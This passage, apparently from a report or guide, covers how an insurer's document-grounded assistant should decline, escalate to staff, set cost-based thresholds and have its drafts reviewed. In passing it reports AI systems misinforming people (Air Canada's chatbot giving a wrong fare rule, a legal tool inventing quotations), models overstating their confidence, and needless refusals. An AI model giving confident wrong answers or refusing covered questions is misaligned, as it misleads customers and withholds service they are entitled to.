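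Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, isolated the effect of telling models to use only the facts provided. He asked six models 125 questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlapped with the correct answer. With no facts in the prompt, the models scored 0.299 when they were free to use their own knowledge. They scored 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts, since that instruction left them nothing to answer from.

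It is more useful to know how much the strict instruction hurts performance when the right facts are in the prompt, but Canedo concludes that he cannot measure this with his experiment. The strict prompt also required a particular answer format, and a small change to the scoring software reversed the result. He also retracts his earlier finding that supplying facts made answers to complex questions worse. He had used the strict instruction only in the version with facts, so he could not separate the effect of the facts from that of the instruction.

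These results suggest that strict grounding does little harm when the search succeeds. Mohammadi's larger model lost nothing on the covered parts, and *The RAT* (2026) reports that all three models it tested rarely abstained needlessly when the search had found the evidence. The large losses occur when the evidence is missing and the model could have answered from memory. Declining then lowers the score on public facts, but it is usually the right response to questions about an insurer's private terms, because memory is a poor substitute for the missing evidence.

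The insurer should therefore sort its needless refusals by whether the right passage was in the prompt. If the passage was missing, the model behaved correctly and the insurer should fix the search, perhaps by storing more of the phrasings that customers use. If the passage was there, the instruction or the threshold may be too strict, or the insurer may need a different model. After each change, staff should rerun the canaries and a set of questions that the knowledge base covers, because an assistant that declined everything would pass the canaries.

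## Choosing which questions go to a person

If the assistant tells the scooter's owner that the documents don't address the fire in the hallway, the reply is honest, but he still doesn't know who will pay. An employee could find out for him. The insurer can't pass every question to an employee, or it would have no use for an assistant, so it needs rules for choosing which ones to pass on.

### Two reasons to escalate

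The scooter question should go to a person because the assistant probably can't answer it correctly. Other questions should go to a person however much the assistant knows. For the insurer, these *reserved matters* would include:

- emergencies, such as a customer whose ceiling is coming down as she types
- complaints, including complaints about the assistant
- exceptions to policy, such as a request to waive the 45-day limit after a cancelled flight kept someone away for 47 days
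- legally significant decisions, such as refusing a claim.

The documents clearly show that the customer who was away for 47 days has no cover. The assistant could be 99% sure of that and still be the wrong one to reply, because only an employee with the right authority can waive the limit. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* therefore has a separate category, "authority boundary", for an agent that stops because it lacks the authority to make the decision.

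A confidence score can't identify reserved matters, so the insurer needs fixed rules that run before any score. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system with such rules. The model's signals can suggest a handoff, but ordinary software decides whether to make one, using a running record of the customer's requests for a person and the assistant's requests for clarification. Such rules work only if someone chooses their settings carefully.

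### A phone assistant that callers could not get past

Some GP surgeries in England use software called Emma to answer the phone. It asks callers why they are ringing and sends staff a written request. A person then decides what happens. A caller who can't get through its questions has to reach a receptionist during the call.

Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by a local patient watchdog, describes a failed call to a GP surgery's automated phone system. A patient in severe pain phoned for a same-day appointment because the surgery's app had offered her one a week later. The software couldn't make out what she was saying and kept repeating itself until she was crying. When she described her symptoms, she was told to go to A&E, and she ended the call, which the surgery's figures count as answered.

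Both reasons to escalate applied, since the software couldn't understand her and she may have had an emergency. Healthwatch Doncaster found that surgeries control much of what happens in such calls, often without knowing it. They can set how many times a caller must ask for a person and which phrases transfer the caller immediately. Suppliers said a caller with no smartphone or internet would not automatically reach a person, although a surgery could change that. Surgeries can also keep a list of phone numbers that bypass the software, but hardly any patients know about it. At some surgeries, patients can join the list only by email or online form.

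People mostly contact a watchdog when something has gone wrong, so the report can't show how common such calls are. It also describes surgeries where the software works well and patients who prefer it. Emma's developer, QuantumLoopAI, says that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time and that over 90% of patients report an improvement, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. The same article describes a woman recovering from a stroke who changed surgeries because the software couldn't understand her speech. Being able to ask for a member of staff is little help to callers if the software can't understand the request.

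Easy transfers to a person also have a drawback. Cellan-Jones reports in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!* that patients at a West London surgery learned how to force the software to put them through, and the phone queues came back. The surgery decided to stop using the software.

The insurer could avoid the worst of this by offering a button that connects customers to a person, so that the transfer doesn't depend on what the assistant understands. It should also count abandoned conversations separately from answered ones.

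It matters how early the transfer happens. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 11,069 chats on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. An AI agent handled each chat while a worker supervised. They compared these chats with similar ones that workers handled alone:

| What happened | Share of chats | Customers returning with the same issue within a week | Rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
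|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected an issue beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The software usually detected frustration late in the chat. Workers who took over at that point sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier intervention would help. This is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because the software had picked out customers who were already unhappy, and some of them might have given any worker a low rating. Escalating at the first sign of frustration is still sensible, because waiting doesn't benefit the customer.

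### Deriving the threshold from costs

For questions that aren't reserved, the insurer can compare the cost of a wrong answer with the cost of an employee's time. The method comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerns pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

Suppose a wrong answer costs *W*, an escalation costs *E*, a correct answer costs nothing, and the person is always right. If the assistant has a probability *p* of being correct, answering costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average. Answering is cheaper than escalating when

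(1 − *p*)*W* < *E*

which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − *E*/*W*

With *W* = 50 and *E* = 5, the threshold is 0.9. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct has an expected loss of 10, twice the loss from escalating. At 95%, the expected loss is 2.5, so the assistant should answer.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models that can pass a decision to a person. It proves that no other threshold has a lower expected loss if the model's probabilities are accurate. The threshold also agrees with the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. Compared with escalating, a correct answer reduces the loss by 5 and a wrong one increases it by 45, which matches their 9-to-1 penalty for a threshold of 0.9.

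The rule makes sense only if an escalation costs more than a correct answer and less than a wrong one, a condition set out in the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). The threshold depends only on the ratio of *E* to *W*, so the insurer doesn't need exact prices. Because that ratio varies by subject, the insurer needs different thresholds for different subjects. If a wrong answer about office hours costs 10, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong answer about cover costs 500, it is 0.99. A single threshold of 0.9 would send employees trivial questions and let through risky answers about cover.

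Estimating *p* is harder than estimating the costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But the insurer only has to know which side of the threshold a question falls on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. A consistent error in the estimates still puts some questions on the wrong side. If the assistant overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points, a threshold of 90% lets through answers with only an 80% chance of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes separate thresholds for different classes when the estimates contain errors. The insurer could likewise set one threshold for claims and another for payments, based on how often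 the assistant is right about each.

Models left to decide when to escalate differ widely in how cautious they are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. The prompt gave each model a simple prediction rule and the rule's accuracy. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the rule was about 53% accurate, while GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was about 91% accurate. Llama 3.3 70B escalated more than half the time even when the rule was close to 100% accurate. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted how cautious it would be.

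Telling models the penalties for wrong answers and escalations helped some more than others. When a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-penalty choice 62.0% of the time without being told the penalties and 63.9% when told. It reached 78.8% when it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both changes.

After further training on worked examples, Qwen chose correctly almost every time when the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its share of correct choices at the same cost ratio of four fell to 48–68%. The model had learned to do the arithmetic but still couldn't estimate its own accuracy well. The insurer should therefore apply the threshold in ordinary software and measure how reliable the input is.

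### When the person can also be wrong

Employees make mistakes too. If a person gives a wrong answer with probability *h*, escalating costs *E* + *hW* on average, and the assistant should answer when

*p* > 1 − *h* − *E*/*W*

With *h* = 4%, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.86.

In practice, *h* varies between questions, so a single average can mislead. Suppose the assistant has an 80% chance of being right about a burst pipe and an employee has a 98% chance. Escalating is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of 0.18 × 50 = 9 and costs 5. For a question about battery fires, the assistant might have a 60% chance and the same employee 65%. Escalating avoids an expected loss of only 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which is less than it costs. The employee's time is therefore better spent on the pipe question, even though the assistant is less reliable on batteries. The battery question should go to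 a specialist, or the assistant should decline to answer it.

*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that learn such differences from past cases. Early versions trained the model and the escalation rule together, while some later ones learn only the rule and leave the model unchanged (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026, *To Defer or Not to Defer?*). The insurer would probably want a version that learns only the rule, since it is unlikely to train its own model. For each kind of question, it would need records of the assistant's answer, the employee's answer and the correct one. Few organisations will have these, because employees don't normally answer questions that the assistant has already handled.

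These methods usually choose between the person and the machine, which can waste information from the one not chosen. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that a system combining the model's information with the expert's can be more accurate than one that picks either. For example, an employee might look up who owns the scooter owner's hallway, and the assistant could combine that fact with the clause on liability to neighbours. CHAP supports this by letting an agent ask a person one short question during a task and then carry on. In its example, a customer with two active orders wants to cancel one, and the agent asks which. The protocol allows a default if nobody replies in time. For a question about cover, the safe default would be to decline.

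### What each signal misses

To apply the threshold, the insurer needs some sign of whether an answer is likely to be correct. Five are in common use:

| Signal | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval score | How closely a passage matches the question | Passages on the right topic that lack the answer |
| Sufficiency check | Whether a second model finds enough information in the passages | Wrong or outdated passages that give a definite answer |
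| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate that it is right | Errors that the model is sure of |
| Agreement | How often repeated answers match | Errors that recur every time |
| Claim checking | Whether the passages support each claim | Answers that faithfully repeat a wrong passage, and some contradictions |

A wrong answer based on the old wording's 30-day limit could pass on all five scores, so no threshold makes up for failing to withdraw an old document.

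Developers can also read a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to its own words, without asking it for a number. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small model, answering from supplied documents. More confident answers were right more often, but average confidence and accuracy differed by about 32 percentage points, mostly because the model was overconfident. Many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. The model also declined some questions it usually got right when it did answer. If an assistant escalates whenever it declines, some of those escalations will waste an employee's time.

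Agreement between repeated answers predicts correctness well on some subjects and badly on others. Saketos and colleagues had small Qwen models answer each question 20 times. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, answers with more agreement were more often correct. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, accuracy barely changed with agreement until all 20 answers matched. Even then, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

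With a threshold of 0.9, agreement between answers would never justify answering a medical question. An organisation that had tested this signal only on maths might treat 20 matching answers to a medical question as nearly certain to be right, when between a fifth and a third of such answers are wrong. In simulations on the medical questions, a rule that used agreement without adjusting it had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best rule that learned from experts' corrections.

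A signal can also look good for the wrong reason. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studied escalation from a small model to a larger one, not to a person. It scored each signal by how often the signal ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Disagreement among several answers sampled from the small model scored 0.871 on GSM8K. It also did well on an artificial arithmetic test, but so did a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question. On that test, sampling several answers added nothing beyond what was visible in the question.

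They also tried a signal that takes less computation, which looks up how the models did on similar past questions. It scored 0.908 on one dataset and 0.518 on another, barely better than guessing. They had predicted the drop before running the second test. In very regular datasets, questions that look alike are also about equally hard, so the lookup mostly measures difficulty. Customers' questions are less regular. "Am I covered for a burst pipe?" and "Am I covered for a burst pipe in my holiday home?" look alike, but one may be far harder.

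The tests of error detection also apply to escalation to a person, because whether the small model is wrong doesn't depend on who takes over. The cost calculations don't apply, because they compare one model with another. Pishehvar and colleagues warn that generating ten answers per question can cost more than using the large model every time, but ten short answers cost little compared with several minutes of an employee's time. Escalating to the large model also didn't help on a set of questions about obscure facts, because neither model could answer them, but an employee can open the claims file. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) tests a rule for handing over partway through an answer, but only from one coding model to a larger one.

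The insurer should therefore test each signal on a few hundred of its own questions whose answers staff have marked right or wrong. It should also test a simple rule based on the question's topic, because a signal that can't beat this rule isn't worth using. It can then combine the useful signals in a small statistical model, as Joren and colleagues did with confidence and sufficiency.

### One week of escalations

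Suppose the insurer combines its signals into a detector that catches 90% of the 800 uncovered questions and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,200. The week's escalations are then:

- 0.90 × 800 = 720 uncovered questions
- 0.05 × 9,200 = 460 covered questions

The detector escalates 1,180 questions and misses 80 that it should have escalated. The assistant answers the remaining 8,820, so its coverage is 88.2%. Nearly two in five of the escalations are unnecessary.

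Changing the detector's threshold changes both kinds of error. The table uses invented but plausible settings, with *W* = 50 and *E* = 5. To keep the sums simple, we assume that the assistant gets every missed question wrong and every covered question right, and that the employees make no mistakes.

| Uncovered questions caught | Covered questions flagged | Total escalated | Missed | Weekly cost |
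|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5% | 526 | 320 | 18,630 |
| 80% | 2% | 824 | 160 | 12,120 |
| 90% | 5% | 1,180 | 80 | 9,900 |
| 95% | 10% | 1,680 | 40 | 10,400 |
| 98% | 20% | 2,624 | 16 | 13,920 |

An escalation costs a tenth as much as a wrong answer, so escalating more questions is worthwhile only if at least one in ten of them would have received a wrong answer. This is the 0.9 threshold applied to a group of questions. Moving from catching 80% of wrong answers to catching 90% meets this condition, because it adds 356 escalations and prevents 80 wrong answers, or more than one in five. Moving from 90% to 95% adds 500 escalations and prevents only 40 wrong answers, or one in 12.5, which is too few. If a wrong answer cost 100, the 95% setting would be the cheapest, at 12,400 a week.

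The total leaves out reserved matters, which have to be added to it. It also leaves out wrong answers to covered questions, which this detector isn't designed to find.

Published tests of handoffs often use two other measures. *Recall* is the share of necessary escalations that the system makes, here 90%. *Precision* is the share of its escalations that are necessary, here 720 out of 1,180, or 61%. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports more than 90% on both for an assistant that questions customers and routes them to the right team.

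Precision depends on the share of test cases that need a person. If half of them did, the insurer's same detector would have a precision of 95%. To reach 90% in the insurer's actual week, it could wrongly flag at most 80 of the 9,200 covered questions, or less than 0.9%. A buyer should ask a vendor for the rate of wrong flags and apply it to their own mix of questions.

The definition of a handoff matters too. *SCOPE* (2026) includes a test that compares whether a conversation warranted escalation with whether the agent's last reply escalated it. Escalation includes transferring the customer, opening a ticket for a specialist and promising that an employee will make contact, but not giving the customer a phone number or a link to a general support page. The insurer should count handoffs the same way, or the assistant could appear to escalate well by telling people to ring the helpline.

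### When reviewers cannot take every escalation

Suppose the insurer's employees can answer 900 escalated questions a week but 1,180 arrive. The backlog grows by 280 a week, and after four weeks a new question waits more than a week for a reply.

Saketos and colleagues include this delay in the cost of escalating. A question that joins a long queue takes up an employee's time and delays other questions, so the threshold should fall as the queue grows. If the delay adds 3 to the insurer's usual cost of 5, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 1 − 8/50 = 0.84. The assistant then escalates only the more doubtful questions and answers the rest itself. When experts fell behind in their simulations, rules that factored in the queue generally did much better than rules that did not. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) applies a similar idea to content moderation, weighing the expected harm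 from a wrong automatic decision against the extra load on human reviewers.

These models offer only two choices, so when the queue is full, the customer gets the machine's answer, however doubtful it is. The insurer's assistant can also decline to answer and tell the customer that a reply from a person will take time. Leaving a customer without an answer does some harm, but usually less than wrongly telling her that she has cover.

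Employees should have time set aside for reserved matters, so that an emergency never waits behind a backlog of doubtful answers. The insurer can rank everything else by expected loss, (1 − *p*)*W*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right and *W* is the loss if it is wrong. An answer about cover with *p* = 0.7 and *W* = 500 has an expected loss of 150, while an answer about office hours with *p* = 0.4 and *W* = 10 has an expected loss of 6. The question about cover should go first, even though the office-hours answer is more likely to be wrong.

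A weekly average can hide shortages, since a hard frost could bring a week's worth of burst pipes in two days. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a limit for each expert in each period, because balancing work over a month doesn't guarantee that it's balanced every day. Each person also needs a separate limit, because the insurer's one battery specialist can't take every question about fires. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that a system with only one overall budget could send every task to the same agent.

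The insurer can also use the table to decide whether to hire. If its staff can handle only 900 escalations a week, it has to use the 80% setting, which costs 12,120 a week, compared with 9,900 for the 90% setting. It could therefore pay up to 2,220 a week beyond the normal handling costs for enough staff to use the 90% setting. Adding documents may be cheaper. CHAP treats a high abstention rate as a possible sign of missing documents or unclear policies. If 50 of the week's escalations concern batteries, one approved page on batteries could remove most of them.

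The threshold also affects what the insurer learns. An employee's reply shows whether the assistant would have been right, but nobody checks the answers the assistant sends without review. If the assistant looks reliable on holiday homes after a few early successes, the system may stop escalating those questions, and the insurer may never discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues guard against this by using the lowest plausible estimate of the assistant's accuracy until experts have checked enough cases. The insurer can also send employees a small random sample of the answers its detector would have let through, and use the results in an audit.

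## Reviewing drafts and escalated questions

Some of the insurer's 1,180 weekly escalations reach an employee with a draft answer attached. How much work a draft saves depends mainly on whether it has sources the employee can open.

### Checking a draft with and without sources

Suppose an ungrounded model drafts a reply to the customer with the burst pipe: "You are not covered, because the limit is 30 days." The reviewer has no source text to check this against, so he has to find the policy wording that applies to her, locate the clause on empty homes, read its exceptions and decide whether she is covered. He would do the same work without a draft. Reading "30 days" first may also bias him, so he should do the research before he looks at the draft.

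A grounded draft that gives the limit as 45 days links to a clause, which the reviewer can read in seconds. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers, some with known errors, using the full source document, passages picked from it by keyword search, or a model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and the quality was comparable. They also decided quickly with the explanations, but relied on them too much and became less accurate. The insurer should therefore show reviewers the clause rather than a second model's argument that the draft is right.

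Comparing a draft with its citations still misses some errors. The draft may omit something the customer needs, the cited document may be out of date, or the search may never have found the deciding passage. Every sentence can match its source in all three cases. A reviewer can look for these errors by working in this order:

1. Read the question before the draft and list what a full answer must settle. For the burst pipe, that includes which policy the customer has, whether the property is her main home and how long it stood empty.
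2. Check that the cited document applies to her product, region and dates. This catches the old wording with the 30-day limit, which no comparison of sentences would.
3. Compare each claim with the cited text, paying particular attention to numbers and to words such as "may" and "normally".
4. Read the rest of the clause and any section it refers to. If the next paragraph requires customers to report water damage within 14 days, a draft that omits the deadline could cost her the claim.
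5. Search the knowledge base again in different words, such as "second property". This may turn up the separate limit for holiday homes.
6. Check the facts against the customer's file and redo any arithmetic, such as converting six weeks to 42 days.

For a question about office hours, the reviewer can stop after the third step. An answer that confirms or refuses cover deserves all six.

Software can help reviewers find what a summary left out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for lawyers who check summaries of sworn pre-trial testimony. The nine transcripts in the demonstration average about 3,760 lines, so finding omissions takes a long time. A model lists the facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers, then marks each one as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer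 can click through to the testimony.

The prototype also checks citations. In one example, a summary stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony supported the amount but didn't specify life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient. When a lawyer has two competing summaries, it highlights the facts that appear in only one.

An insurer could use the same method to list every condition in a clause and show which ones a draft omits. But a model also writes the list, so the list could omit the same exception as the draft. The method works only on the text it receives, so it can't reveal a passage the search missed. Farzi and colleagues demonstrate the tool but don't test whether it helps lawyers catch more errors.

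### Whether people open the sources

Experiments with ordinary users suggest that most people don't check citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links found by a web search for the answer, while others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

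Participants rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with no citations. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and more than half of the people who saw citations never checked one.

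People who checked citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this to mean that people checked because they already had doubts, but finding an irrelevant link could also cause doubt. The experiment shows that a bad citation can raise confidence, but because it didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, it doesn't show how often that leads to a bad decision.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) later found similar behaviour with several current assistants. ChatGPT's users checked references the most, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Users remained highly satisfied even with assistants whose references were less accurate.

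In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some people with high trust in chatbots accepted answers unchecked or asked the same chatbot to confirm them. Participants also agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when it sounded warm, so the insurer might leave friendly phrasing out of drafts until a reviewer has checked the facts.

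Citations can help people reject wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people use AI advice. It distinguishes doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it, because someone can doubt an answer and use it anyway. In one experiment it describes, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on incorrect answers when sources accompanied them. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

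This is compatible with the results on trust. A citation makes an answer look more credible to readers who don't open the source, but it helps those who do to find errors. That is another reason to show reviewers the clause itself.

General warnings do little. Medical students who saw ChatGPT's standard warning that it can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't see it. Telling people where a system tends to fail seems more promising, and Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which this helped people detect errors in three areas. For the insurer's reviewers, a warning that "the assistant often leaves out exceptions and turns 'we may pay' into 'we will pay'" should be more useful than "AI can make mistakes".

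### What trained reviewers catch

Most of these participants did not check answers for a living. The prescription study by Liu and colleagues, which also measured the model's hallucinations, tested two junior pharmacists. Each reviewed about half of the 213 prescriptions alone and, in a separate session, the other half with the assistant's alerts. The half that one pharmacist reviewed alone was the half that the other reviewed with alerts, so every prescription was reviewed once each way. Each alert linked to text from a drug's package insert, and the pharmacist could accept it, change it or dismiss it. Experts had independently judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

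| | Pharmacist alone | Assistant alone | Pharmacist with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, of 213 | 176 (82.6%) | 198 (93.0%) | 207 (97.2%) |
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught, of 62 | 34 | 62 | 61 |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged, of 151 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Average review time | 2.33 minutes | not applicable | 1.12 minutes |

This is good evidence for human review, because the pharmacists with the assistant were more accurate than either alone. They dismissed ten of its 15 false alarms and wrongly dismissed only one real problem. They also took about half the time, not counting the 15 to 30 seconds the model spent on each prescription beforehand. More experienced pharmacists might gain less.

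The pharmacists still accepted a third of the assistant's false alarms, which led to all five of the appropriate prescriptions they wrongly flagged with its help. A more serious limitation is that the assistant flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, so the study didn't test whether the pharmacists would catch a problem that the assistant missed. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may look less carefully at prescriptions without an alert, and they recommend auditing these regularly.

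In this sample, 29% of prescriptions had a problem and 80% of the alerts were right. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% of prescriptions had a problem, about 35% of the alerts would be right. Reviewers would then have to dismiss about two out of three alerts, and may start to do so out of habit.

### How review becomes a formality

When most drafts are good, reviewers can fall into the opposite habit of approving everything. If 2% of drafts are wrong and each review takes six minutes, a reviewer sees one wrong draft every five hours on average. A reviewer who approved every draft without reading it would be right 98% of the time and would appear efficient.

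The insurer therefore has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. If a share *e* of drafts is wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of wrong answers that reach customers is

*e* × (1 − *c*)

If 10% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, 1% of all answers will still be wrong. If they catch only 30%, 7% will be wrong, and most of the benefit of review is lost even though a person approved every answer.

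To estimate *c*, a supervisor can plant drafts with known errors in the queue and remove them before they reach a customer. One draft might give the 30-day limit with a working link to the old wording, and another might omit the exception for holiday homes. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. Some of the planted drafts should be wrong even though every sentence matches its citation, because a quick comparison will miss those errors. The insurer should tell staff that it does this, and should use the results first to improve training or lighten the workload.

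### Responsibility for unchecked answers

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns a lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record who filed AI-drafted briefs without checking them properly. A US federal court had appointed him to represent a man appealing his sentence in a drug case. A member of his staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, which drafted the opening brief. The lawyer spent six hours adding to the draft and filed it, then repeated the process for a reply brief. The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

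The judges found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although the sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had cancelled an increase, but for a narrow reason irrelevant to this appeal. Anyone who opened the cited sources would have found these errors, which belong to the third step of the checking order. The lawyer admitted that he had not adequately reviewed the draft.

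The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer and that he should not have left staff to supervise the AI-generated work. It refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

In 2023, Casetext, the original developer of CoCounsel, claimed that the tool would answer from "known, reliable data sources" or not at all (LLRX, *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, 2026). One case can't show how often CoCounsel makes mistakes, because courts don't write opinions about briefs without errors. The Sixth Circuit cites the study by Magesh and colleagues to warn that tools from trusted providers can be inaccurate too.

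The lawyer was responsible to the court for the work he signed. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) addresses a company's responsibility for answers that go straight to customers. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that contradicted it by ruling out applications after travel.

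Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal found that it had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

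This suggests that a link to the correct clause would be a poor defence for the insurer if the answer was wrong. Staff have to check sources because the insurer can't expect its customers to do so.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline gave no information about the nature of the chatbot and did not supply the contract terms it relied on. The legal test was whether it had taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. A company that could document careful review might do better, but relying on that would be risky.

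Lawyers were still turning to *Moffatt* for guidance in October 2026. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) write that no reported South African case has yet tested a company's liability for its AI chatbot. They expect that local courts may reason similarly to *Moffatt*, and they warn that a company's exposure may extend to AI systems its service providers run.

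### What to send with an escalation

A reviewer can work through the checks quickly only if the escalation includes the necessary information. For the scooter fire, it could look like this:

| What the reviewer receives | Example |
|---|---|
| The question in the customer's words, the earlier conversation and the policy number | "My scooter caught fire in our shared hallway. Does my policy pay for the hallway?" |
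| The search queries and the passages found, with document titles and dates | Passages on fire damage and liability to neighbours, but nothing on batteries or shared areas |
| The reason for escalating | The passages do not contain the answer. |
| Any draft, labelled as unchecked | None |
| What the assistant has already told the customer | The documents do not cover this, and an employee will reply within two working days. |

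The reason for escalating determines who should receive the question and what they should do first. If the evidence is missing, someone has to research the answer. If the customer wants an exception to the 45-day limit, the question should go directly to an employee who can grant one. If two documents conflict, the reviewer also has to alert whoever maintains them, or the same question will come back.

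The search queries help the reviewer avoid repeating searches that already failed. The original conversation should stay attached even if the system adds a summary, because a model can drop a detail or make it sound more certain than it was. For example, if the scooter's owner wrote that he thinks the battery was faulty, the summary might say that it was.

A draft is useful when the passages support it. They will probably support the drafts for many of the 460 covered questions that the insurer's detector wrongly flags each week, and the reviewer may only have to approve the answer. For an uncovered question, any draft that gives an answer is likely to be a guess, so the system should leave it out. Showing the passages before the draft would encourage reviewers to form their own view first.

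### How many reviewers the insurer needs

If each escalation takes six minutes on average, the weekly workload is

1,180 × 6 ÷ 60 = 118 hours

Suppose each reviewer has 30 hours a week for this work after breaks, training and meetings. Three reviewers provide 90 hours, enough for 900 questions. Four provide 120 hours, which covers the workload with only two hours to spare.

That is too little, because questions don't arrive evenly. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and one server, the average number of questions waiting or being handled is

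ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the workload divided by the available hours. With four reviewers, ρ is 118 ÷ 120, and the average is 59 questions. With five, ρ is 118 ÷ 150, and the average falls to about four. The model treats the team as one very fast reviewer, so the numbers are only rough. It still shows that a fifth reviewer would cut waiting times far more than the 25% increase in staff suggests.

The six-minute average may also be too low. If the 460 covered questions take three minutes each, the average leaves just under eight minutes for each of the 720 uncovered ones. Researching who pays for a burnt hallway could easily take longer. At 15 minutes per uncovered question, the weekly workload rises to 203 hours, and the insurer needs at least seven reviewers. The insurer should therefore time the two groups of questions separately before hiring.

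Reviewing every answer would be much more expensive. At six minutes each, 10,000 answers a week would take 1,000 hours and require 34 reviewers. With that workload, the insurer would probably shorten the reviews, which could easily become a formality.

### Turning replies into approved documents

If several customers ask about scooter batteries, an employee shouldn't have to research the answer each time. The reviewer can mark a reply as filling a gap in the knowledge base. An editor then collects similar replies, writes a general answer and sends it to the person responsible for that part of the policy. Once that person approves the answer, it goes into the knowledge base with the products and dates it applies to.

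Copying the reply itself into the knowledge base would be risky. Suppose the employee opens the scooter owner's file and finds that an underwriter agreed to special cover for shared areas. She correctly tells him that the insurer will pay for the hallway. If that reply becomes an approved page, the assistant will tell other customers the same thing, which will be false for most of them. Claim checking would not catch the error, because the answers would match the page.

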